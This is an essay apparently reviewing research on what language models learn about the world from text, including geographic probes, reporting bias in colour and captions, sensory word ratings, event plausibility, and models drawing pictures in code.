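*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis of the worldwide places and the historical figures, but replaced Llama 2's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers. "Los Angeles", for example, was represented by the average of the lists for its two words. No network processes the name, so anything the probe recovers must come from fixed associations between words. Across three standard sets of embeddings, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

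Averaging can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec. This method gives each Wikipedia article its own list of numbers, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the places and people that have such a list.

| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
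|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, whole article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By R², the article embeddings match Pythia on places and come close to Llama 2 on people. But their typical error on places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama 2's. This difference doesn't show in R² because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can offset many good predictions. Pythia evidently locates most names much better than the article embeddings do and a few much worse.

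The comparison also favours the article embeddings in two ways. Barenholtz gives them the identity of each place or person, whereas a language model has to infer it from the name. The embeddings come from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. He presents them as proof that associations can achieve this much, not as a fair competitor to Llama 2.

### Countries, and places within them

Barenholtz's most useful comparison is with a baseline that is given only each place's country and predicts the average position of that country's places. It gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama 2. A high R² on this dataset therefore shows little more than that a model usually encodes which country a place is in. Similarly, a baseline given only the century in which a person died gets an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places, because the deaths span nearly 2,800 years.

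A map should also show where places are within a country. To measure this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the true and the predicted positions and correlated what was left. For Llama 2 7B the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Llama did clearly better, but even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

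Another of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to Llama 2. He removed everything in its activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had probably missed some of this information because getting the country right reduces its error much more than getting the position within the country right. When he also removed what static embeddings could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 therefore has a fair amount of information about positions within countries that these embeddings don't explain, at least not linearly.

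Gurnee and Tegmark's result for the United States also supports this, since knowing the country doesn't help locate places that are all in the same one. But knowing the state could help, and Barenholtz did not test static embeddings on that dataset.

### What happens when a continent is missing

Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. With every source of numbers, the probes did worse than always guessing the average, with R² between −0.03 and −0.94. When he tested on the Americas, the median longitude error for Llama 2 was 152 degrees, nearly halfway around the world.

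This looks like strong evidence against a map, but a linear probe could fail the test even if the model had a perfect one. Suppose a model stores the exact position of every place on a globe. For places on the equator at longitude θ, the two numbers that matter are cos θ and sin θ. A linear probe that has trained on places at 10°, 100° and 150° east will learn approximately

longitude = 83 − 75 cos θ + 4 sin θ,

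which is right for all three. For a place at 100° west, it gives about 92° east. The probe has to convert the model's coordinates into ours, and a formula that works for Europe, Asia and Australia can be badly wrong for America. So the failure shows that these probes don't generalise to new continents, but it leaves open whether the model has a map.

### Which words reveal where a place is

Barenholtz looked for common words whose GloVe embeddings are more similar to the names of places in one part of the world than another, to find out what a probe might be using. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", presumably because newspapers in India and Australia use them. Names of western places are closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", and names of southern places to "madagascar" and "dengue". These similarities correlate with latitude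 or longitude at up to 0.45, though none of the words gives a coordinate.

He found something similar with emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had decoded emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion or use a synonym. On stories written under the same rule, averaged static embeddings identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Stories about grief share many words even if none of them contains "grief", so leaving the answer out of a test doesn't remove the words associated with it.

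Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't distinguish a map from associations, not that language models lack maps. He also concludes that researchers should always report how well static embeddings do on the same items. Both conclusions seem right. His results also count against the view that text doesn't contain what writers leave unsaid, since even a crude average of word associations picks up location from spelling.

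### Learning that outgrew co-occurrence

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used small models to try to separate learning from co-occurrence more directly. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on what was happening, and gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The "book" in the note "takes book from mother" started out no more related to the spoken "book" in "what's that? a book" than to any other word, so the model had to learn the connection.

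They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, from scratch with 4, 12 or 18 layers, and repeated each experiment five times from different random starting points. They then tested 100 common nouns in ten contexts each. In one, a note says that the child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers compared the probability of "book" as the next spoken word with its probability when the note mentioned a different object, such as a toy. Their measure, averaged over contexts and 99 alternative objects, is

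G = log [P(word | matching note) / P(word | other note)].

If the model has learned no connection, G is about zero. In the transformers it rose throughout training.

At each stage the researchers also calculated R², which measures how well co-occurrence explained the differences in G between nouns. They measured co-occurrence as the logarithm of the number of 512-token stretches that contained both versions of a noun. R² rose sharply at first and then fell, while G kept rising. In an LSTM, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, R² kept growing but G hardly did. Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers start with co-occurrence and later learn something richer.

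R² may also fall because a model has learned the rare nouns almost as well as the common ones. R² measures whether nouns with more co-occurrences have a larger G, so the counts would then no longer predict the differences in G, even if the model learned every noun from co-occurrence. The counts also ignore indirect associations, like the one that linked "gears" to "brakes" through "car".

Wu and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, and the researchers identified those that carried it from the noun in the note to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. In the 12-layer model, after 20,000 training steps, there were about seven of these heads per context. Switching them off raised the average penalty on the right word from 4.77 to 5.62, which cuts its probability roughly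 in half. Switching off the same number of other heads left the penalty almost unchanged, at 4.76. The model was therefore using a specific mechanism to connect the two tokens. The notes are still text, so this experiment links words to words, though the researchers found a similar but weaker pattern when they replaced the notes with images.

### Changing the map and watching the answers

Researchers can also test whether a model uses a decoded map by changing the model's activations, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board. Gurnee and Tegmark tried this on a small scale with dates. They fixed the activation of a single neuron in Llama 2 7B at different values, which changed the decade the model gave for when a famous song, film or book was written.

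In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed the activations for a city in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so that the location a probe decoded from them moved towards or away from the true one. They then had the model complete "is located in the country of". Moving the decoded location away reduced accuracy almost to zero, but moving it closer improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence for a map, because a large enough change to the activations could disrupt many things besides location.

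Chen and colleagues also moved Tokyo's decoded location to Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, trained to identify the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then scored Argentina and Brazil higher and Japan and China lower. This effect is more specific, but it was too small to change the classifier's answer.

The clearest results so far are for the calendar. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The activations for the seven possible answers form a circle. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with successive points along this circle, for example from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they instead used points on a straight line through the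 middle of the circle, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day.

The shape therefore affects the model's answers. Researchers could run a similar experiment with a map by gradually shifting a city's activations from Lisbon's to Warsaw's and checking whether the model's answers about its country, climate and neighbours change together and in a sensible order.

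*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports more mixed results for spatial reasoning. Probes recovered some spatial information, with R² up to about 0.4, and changing activations in the middle layers shifted the models' answers. But the information was fragmented and had little influence on the models' decisions.

### Regions the model has not seen

Leaving a region out of a probe's training tests the probe rather than the model, because the model's own training text still covers that region. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead left regions out of the model's training. They fine-tuned three models on Airbnb listings from Los Angeles and London to describe a location from its coordinates, and withheld the listings from some parts of each city.

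When the researchers wrote the coordinates as ordinary text, the models were best at recalling descriptions they had trained on. They did better in the withheld areas when each coordinate was instead given as a list of numbers designed so that nearby places have similar lists. As text, 33.99 and 34.01 look quite different even though they are close together. The original training could still have included something about the withheld areas, but probably not much that the models could use, since two of the three models did worse before fine-tuning than picking a description at random.

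### Questions that need distances

A model that knows only countries should do badly when a question depends on exact positions. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them from 2025, on such questions without tools or written reasoning. The models were good at identifying countries. But when asked which city is at a given latitude and longitude, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only 23% of the time. Models often named a famous city in the right country, much as GPT-3.5 had answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on calculating the distance between two points from their coordinates, which requires only a formula.

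Researchers can rule out associations with countries and spellings by inventing places that have no climate, language or history. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, scattered 1,024 numbered points over a square 100 kilometres wide and trained a small language model on sentences that gave the distance and direction from one point to another, but never a point's coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model's average error on the distances between the other pairs was 0.11%, and after training on 40% it was 2.63%. A nonlinear probe could locate points it hadn't trained on to within about 1.2 kilometres on average, compared with 39 kilometres for the model before this training.

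This is good evidence that a language model can build a map from partial descriptions, but the descriptions were exact and plentiful, unlike most writing about places. The model was also worse at using its map than at building it. Xia and colleagues next trained it on shortest routes along a grid of roads, leaving out 200 of the points. On routes between those points, it set off in roughly the right direction but never found the exact shortest path. When the training included routes between those points and others, it found the shortest path 84% of the time.

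Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found a similar problem. He trained transformers on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, which were identified by code numbers instead of names. The questions were about such things as distances, angles and whether two lines cross, and never gave coordinates. A model trained on all seven kinds developed a recognisable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and trained the model further on questions about them. Training on angle questions also let the model answer other kinds of question about the new cities to a considerable extent, but training on distance questions let it use them only for distances. So even when a probe can read a map from a model, the model may not add a new place to that map in a way that its other abilities can use.

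## Which unstated facts models learn and which they miss

Researchers have tested models on facts that writers tend to leave out, such as the colour of a banana or whether a cup is to the left of a plate. Models do much better on some of these facts than on others, and reporting bias explains a good part of the difference.

### How far text departs from the world

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), measured reporting bias by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appears about 15 times as often as "was on time". The researchers also had actual crash counts for the United States in 2006, when motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and aeroplanes 83 times. Yet plane crashes are mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes in the web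 text, which is about 2,700 times as many mentions per crash.

They explain the bias with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People also prefer to write about things that interest them, so a rare but trivial fact, such as a scratch on someone's arm, goes unmentioned too. We can put this as

M(x) ∝ F(x) · R(x),

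where F(x) is how often x happens, R(x) is the chance that a writer mentions it when it does, and M(x) is how often it appears in text. A program that treats M as if it were F will go wrong whenever R varies.

Text contains evidence of ordinary facts that writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Writing that someone dropped a glass "but it didn't break" implies that glasses often break when dropped. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that programs should look for sentences like these instead of counting direct statements. They still thought reporting bias might, at worst, limit how much human knowledge a program could ever learn from text.

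### The colour of a banana

Colour became the standard test of this worry. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books. If nine in ten bananas are yellow and the rest are green, writers would have to be about 39 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one to produce this ratio. This is plausible because people rarely have a reason to call a banana yellow.

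Paik and colleagues asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with a few (such as apples) and 115 that can be almost any colour (such as shirts). In the scanned books, a colour word precedes the names of objects that can be almost any colour about 20% of the time, but the names of single-colour objects less than 6% of the time. The colour word that most often precedes a single-colour object's name matches its typical colour in only 44% of cases.

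Language models of the time did no better than these counts. When asked to fill in the last word of sentences like "Most bananas are", GPT-2 chose the right colour for 40% of the single-colour objects and RoBERTa, another text-only model, for 43%. Even these scores are generous, because they use each model's best result from several wordings for every object. The models' answers also matched the books more closely than they matched the workers' ratings.

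Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to shape, material and size in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, and found that larger models did no better. They also noticed a different kind of error in text. Wikipedia most often gives the colour of penguins as blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species.

But all these models were small. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tried the colour questions on much larger text-only models, including versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The table shows how often each model answered correctly about single-colour objects when the prompt included five worked examples.

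| Source of the answer | Parameters | Right colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from scanned books | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-3 Ada | about 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | about 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie | about 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | about 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Across all the objects, the correlation between PaLM's answers and people's ratings rose from 0.53 in the smallest version to 0.66 in the largest, while the correlation with the books fell from 0.62 to 0.60. Models in the same family generally train on the same text, so the larger ones probably made better use of the same biased evidence. Reporting bias therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what a model can learn from text, at least for colour.

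It is less clear how the larger models did this. The counts include only colour words that come before the object, so they miss sentences like "Bananas are yellow", which must appear in plenty of children's books. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may simply remember longer passages better, which would favour the view that models learn these facts from explicit examples. They also suggest that a model may learn how writers use "most". The question was about the colour of "most" bananas, and people who write "green banana" are rarely talking about most bananas. A model that had learned this would be inferring what writers leave out, as the prediction argument requires.

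These results are now historical. Even in 2022, the test had little left to measure. The researchers examined ten errors by PaLM and considered only one a clear mistake (it gave red as the color of picnic baskets). The leading models now also train on images, so asking them about bananas would no longer show what they learned from text.

### What caption writers leave out

Training on images doesn't remove reporting bias, because people also leave things out when they describe a picture. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures. Unlike a text-only model, these models get pictures that show where everything is, but the captions lack the words for it.

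Kamath and colleagues used Grice's principles to predict four things people leave out. People write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left, because saying so would suggest the order mattered. They write "a group of cats" to avoid counting six. They don't mention that a picture contains no parrots, or that a ball in the air will come down. To check these predictions, the researchers searched large caption collections for words such as "left of", "before" and "not", then read a sample of the matches to discard irrelevant ones like "jeans under $25".

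The table first gives the results for LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, then three models' scores on multiple-choice and counting questions. The two people who tried each test answered every question correctly.

| | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of LAION captions | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 11% | 25% | 50% |
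| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

OpenCLIP, trained only on LAION, did best on counting, the kind of information that LAION's captions contain most often. It scored worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". For example, it would treat the caption "a car that is not red" as a good match for a picture of a red car.

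The rarity of these words can't be the whole explanation, since 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million. OpenCLIP is trained only to match captions to pictures, and the words "cat" and "dog" are usually enough to do that without "left of". Each example therefore hardly affected its score and taught it little. A model trained to predict every word of a caption, however, is penalized whenever it gets "left" wrong.

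Kamath and colleagues also compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in size and amount of training. Increasing either made no difference to how well the models handled position or the order of events, and very little difference to how well they handled negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human level would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall.

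The paper's title is too strong for models other than OpenCLIP. By 2024, o1 and some of its competitors made few mistakes about position, though the photographs were simple ones of two household objects. Their developers haven't published enough about the training to show whether this accuracy came from size, better captions or something else. Negation was still hard for all of these models.

People can easily supply the missing information when asked. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions used for COCO, a well-known caption collection, 8 captions mentioned a position, 23 a count, 2 a negation and 2 what came before or after. When people were asked to include all four, the numbers rose to 14, 39, 52 and 44. This comparison slightly exaggerates the last difference, because COCO's instructions tell people not to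 describe the past or future. Requiring captions of at least 50 words roughly doubled the positions and counts but produced no negations or mentions of what came before or after.

People can therefore put these facts into words, but they leave them unstated. Supplying the facts to a model helped modestly in the one case the researchers tried. They further trained the model LLaVA on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%.

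### Smell, touch and movement

Some experiences may be harder to put into words than the position of a cat. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,400 English words, which thousands of people had rated in two earlier projects. Some questions were about a word's general character, such as how pleasant or exciting it is and how easily it brings an image to mind. Others were about how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, or through actions with five parts of the body.

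The models got almost the same instructions as the people. The main change was to ask how "human beings" experience each word, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

When GPT-3.5, a text-only model, rated how pleasant words are, its ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the average ratings of many people. Correlations were also above 0.5 for most of the other general questions, but the models did clearly worse on questions about the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model agrees with an individual person as well as another person does. The table gives the number of questions on which they found no evidence that the model agrees less than another person does.

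| Model | Training data | General character (7 questions) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the questions most closely related to vision. The strength of that relation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues conclude that learning from images probably helps, including with touch, which people's ratings link to sight.

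This conclusion is less certain because GPT-4 was also a generally better model than GPT-3.5. In a later check, DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that much of GPT-4's advantage came from something other than images. Xu and colleagues take the DeepSeek-V3 result as support for their main finding, that models still have trouble with the senses and movement.

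The researchers offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. Writers may seldom describe what their limbs are doing, in which case more or better text could help. Or this knowledge may depend on having a body, as Collins's somatic knowledge does. The ratings can't show which explanation is right. They also measure something narrower than experience, since a model could learn exactly how people rate the smell of a rose without being able to recognise that smell.

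Other gaps that look sensory may have a simpler cause. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, gave models 50 examples of two groups of sentences and asked them to sort new ones. The groups differed in how the sentences looked or sounded, such as whether one letter was capitalized. Most text-only models of the time scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, which Lee and Lim attributed to the models' lack of senses. But these models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters, which would make spelling hard to learn even for a model that could see. GPT-4o, which also trained on images, did much better, and Lee and Lim could not explain why.

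### What people born blind know

People born blind also have to learn about appearance without seeing it. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults on what animals look like. The blind and sighted participants agreed on much but not everything. For example, both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows, according to a summary in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*.

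The blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people find an animal's colour easier to describe than its shape or texture. If blind people mainly remembered what others had told them, they should have known colour best. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. For instance, someone who knows that an animal is a land mammal can infer that it has legs.

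Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that sighted people's language is a poor guide to the typical colours of animals. This is a good objection, because people may not mention a fact even when it is easy to put into words. Reporting bias could then explain the disagreement about colour even if blind people don't rely on inference. It wouldn't explain how they learn about shape and texture, which sighted people find harder to describe, so the case for inference is stronger there.

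A later experiment by Bedny's group avoids the problem by using objects that nobody could have described before. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*, participants heard about things like a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and judged how likely another one was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers. They had no fact about the gem to remember, so they must have been applying a general understanding of how colour works.

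People can also know an object's colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. Similarly, the models that developed a map of cities couldn't use it for every kind of question.

These studies show that a person can learn a lot about appearance without seeing, and not just by memorising descriptions. They are weaker evidence about language models. A blind person has handled cats and fruit, knows how big a hand is, and can ask questions. A text-only model has far more text but none of these advantages.

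### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested whether models learn from text which events are likely. They used pairs of sentences, and a model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability. Both sentences had the same words in a different order, so a model couldn't pass just by giving common words a higher probability. In some pairs, the second event is impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others it is only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

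| | Possible or impossible | Likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| Average of five language models | 96% | 78% |
| MPT, the largest of the five | 97% | 84% |

The formula for reporting bias explains this gap. An impossible event never happens, so it hardly ever appears in text, however eager writers would be to report it. If an unlikely event happens a twentieth as often as its opposite but writers are 20 times as likely to mention it, the two will appear equally often. A model that learns how often events appear in text will then distinguish impossible events from possible ones, but not unlikely events from likely ones.

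Kauf and colleagues offer this as one explanation, and there are probably others. Four of the five models preferred "The trainee taught the craftsman" to the reverse, though writers have no clear reason to report that event more often. Impossible sentences also tend to break a simple rule about a verb, for instance that whoever buys something is a person or an organisation. A model can learn such a rule from all uses of "buy", but it has to learn separately who usually tutors whom. The models averaged 89% on sentences about people and things that were merely untypical, such as an actor winning a battle instead of an award, which fits both explanations.

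The test may also underestimate what the models had learned. A perfect predictor of text should give "The boy tutored the nanny" a probability that matches how often people write it, even if it could also infer that the event is rare. The colour experiments asked about "most" objects, which is closer to asking what the world is like. These models date from 2018 to 2023, and larger models did steadily better on the unlikely events.

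The table compares the kinds of knowledge in these experiments. The scores come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide to which kinds are harder.

| Kind of knowledge | How often writers state it | How well models do |
|---|---|---|
| How pleasant a word is | Often, through the words they use with it | Correlation of 0.90 with people (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour of a single-colour object | Before under 6% of mentions, and often not the typical colour | 82% (largest GPT-3) |
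| Position of things in a photograph | In 0.1% of web captions | 26% (OpenCLIP) to 98% (o1) |
| What is not true of a photograph | In 0.1% of web captions | 13% (OpenCLIP) to 65% (o1) |
| Which body parts an experience involves | Seldom | Below agreement between people (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2) |
| Which events are impossible | Almost never | 96% (average of five models) |
| Which events are unlikely | Seldom, but they over-report the events themselves | 78% (average of the same five) |

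## What models trained without images can draw in code

The tests of colour, position and likely events each covered one kind of fact, while a drawing tests many facts at once. Each rectangle in a picture has two coordinates, a width and a height, so a picture made of ten rectangles needs forty numbers, and prose supplies very few of them.

A person can have this sort of knowledge without sight. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) cites Eşref Armağan, a painter blind from birth who draws scenes in perspective, with near objects covering far ones. But like the blind people in the studies of animals and colour, he can touch many of the things he draws.

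A bad drawing is harder to interpret than a good one. The model may not have learned where the parts go, it may have learned this but fail to express it in code, or the drawing commands may be too limited. The early experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

### A unicorn in TikZ

The best-known early drawing dates from 2022, when Microsoft gave a few of its researchers access to GPT-4 before its release. In *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 episode of the radio programme This American Life, Sébastien Bubeck recalls asking the model for a unicorn in TikZ, a language used mostly for diagrams in scientific papers. The drawing had an oval body, four rectangular legs with little squares for hooves, a mane, an oval head and a tiny yellow triangle for a horn. Bubeck and his colleagues published it in 2023 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, their report on GPT-4.

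Bubeck thinks the drawing's crudeness is evidence that GPT-4 composed it. Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?* quotes him as saying "that's the whole point: it didn't copy it from the Internet". Crudeness alone isn't convincing evidence, because the internet contains plenty of crude drawings, and GPT-4 could have added a triangle to a horse it had memorised.

His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a pink unicorn. The researchers therefore deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, gave the edited code to a new session of GPT-4, and said that the unicorn needed a horn. GPT-4 put one on the head. This is better evidence, since a memorised horn would have ended up near the tail. To place the horn correctly, GPT-4 had to work out from the coordinates which oval was the head. Kamar also mentions stripping down the code, which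 matters because a comment such as "head" would have revealed the answer.

Still, this was a single animal, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 trained on. Bubeck's group treated their early version of GPT-4 as text-only, but Xu and colleagues, in their study of words and the senses, classed the model as trained on both text and images.

### From shapes to scenes

Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, tested drawing on a much larger scale. They used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including an older one called Davinci, and told them to write code in four drawing languages. Llama 2, GPT-J and GPT-2 couldn't reliably produce code that ran, so the main results leave them out. The requests came at three levels of difficulty:

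- 1,500 arrangements of points, lines and shapes, with specified colours, textures and positions
- the 1,000 most common objects in a collection of labelled photographs
- 1,000 scenes described by captions from COCO, such as a chef standing next to a counter with jars

The researchers scored each drawing with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. They ranked all the captions at the same level by how well they matched the drawing and recorded where the true caption came. A score of 100% means that the true caption came first, and random drawings would average 50%. Scores were highest for shapes, lower for objects and lowest for scenes, but some scenes were impressive, including a row of bicycles and a birthday cake in the shape of a car. The models had trouble drawing textures, exact shapes, objects that should touch, shapes in a specific arrangement, and digits.

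The CLIP scores correlated well with people's preferences (0.82), but they are a poor measure of layout. Kamath and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an open model of the same type, does little better than guessing on questions about position. A drawing with the jars under the counter could therefore score almost as well as one with the jars on top.

The models also drew the same thing differently when asked again. MIT's *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models* (2024), a news article about the study, presents this as a hint that they have mental imagery and don't just recite examples. But a model picks its tokens partly at random, which produces variety anyway. When Nedungadi and colleagues compared repeated drawings by eight models, those with more random token choices also tended to vary their layouts more, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

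### Drawing without recognising

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reverse task, recognising a drawing from its code. They gave people two minutes to sketch an object or scene in a simple paint program, which recorded each step as code. They used these sketches instead of code from the internet because the comments and variable names in online code often reveal what it draws. The models then had to pick the right description from five.

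| Model | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% | 20% |
| Davinci | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 21% |

Only GPT-3.5's result for scenes is clearly better than guessing, and the models failed to recognise some things that they could draw well. A general understanding of how shapes make up objects should help with both tasks. But recognition was harder, because a model can draw a cat in whatever way is simplest for it, while the sketches it had to recognise were drawn by people in a hurry.

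An earlier study suggests that how well a model can interpret a drawing from its code depends heavily on the form of the code. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation on LLMs' Visual Understanding Ability Using SVG for Image-Text Bridging*, gave GPT-4 SVG files containing six coloured circles and rectangles, which SVG code identifies by name. When it wrote out its reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 89% of questions such as which shape was closest to the grey one. But it identified only 20% of handwritten digits, which a program had traced into curves with no label for the digit, compared with 10% for guessing.

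*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, with models reading drawings more accurately than they made them. The researchers described up to eight items in sentences such as "A is above B" and asked models to place them on a grid made of keyboard characters. GPT-4.1 got 54% of the relations right when drawing grids, but 73% when describing grids that the researchers had drawn. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, scored 29% and 56%. Reading was easier here because the items had labels and the model only had to compare their positions. To draw a grid, it had to find positions that satisfied every sentence at once. Whether drawing or recognising is harder therefore depends on how much the model has to work out for itself.

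### Correcting a drawing without seeing it

A model's first attempt may leave out some of what it knows about an object. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave models their own code back, told them it didn't accurately represent the object, and asked how they could improve it. The models never saw the picture or received specific criticism. Scores rose over repeated rounds, and after 20 rounds GPT-3.5 drew nearly as well as GPT-4. Choosing the best of 20 separate attempts helped less, so the gain didn't come just from having more tries.

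Sharma told MIT that a model asked for a chair knows things about chairs that it may not draw at first. The corrections support this, since the model received no new information about chairs while making them. It often added a few features at a time, and CLIP probably gives higher scores to drawings with more recognisable features. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models have learned which parts a thing has than that they can detect a misplaced part.

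### Training a vision system on the drawings

Sharma and colleagues also used the drawings to train a vision system. They collected 80,000 drawings and blended them, six at a time, into 1.3 million images. They trained an image-recognition network on these images without labels, then fixed its parameters and trained one linear layer on top of it to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. The table compares the drawings with other material for the unlabelled training.

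| Images in the first stage | Photographs sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| "Dead leaves" (random overlapping shapes) | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Language models' drawings | 36.2% |
| StyleGAN patterns | 38.1% |
| Shaders-21k (images from thousands of small graphics programs) | 44.8% |
| Drawings and Shaders-21k together | 46.0% |
| Real photographs of places | 55.6% |

The drawings were much more useful than fractals, but they beat only the two simplest of the other computer-generated image collections, and adding them to Shaders-21k improved its result by just 1.2 percentage points. MIT's article overstates this by saying that the drawings beat other such collections.

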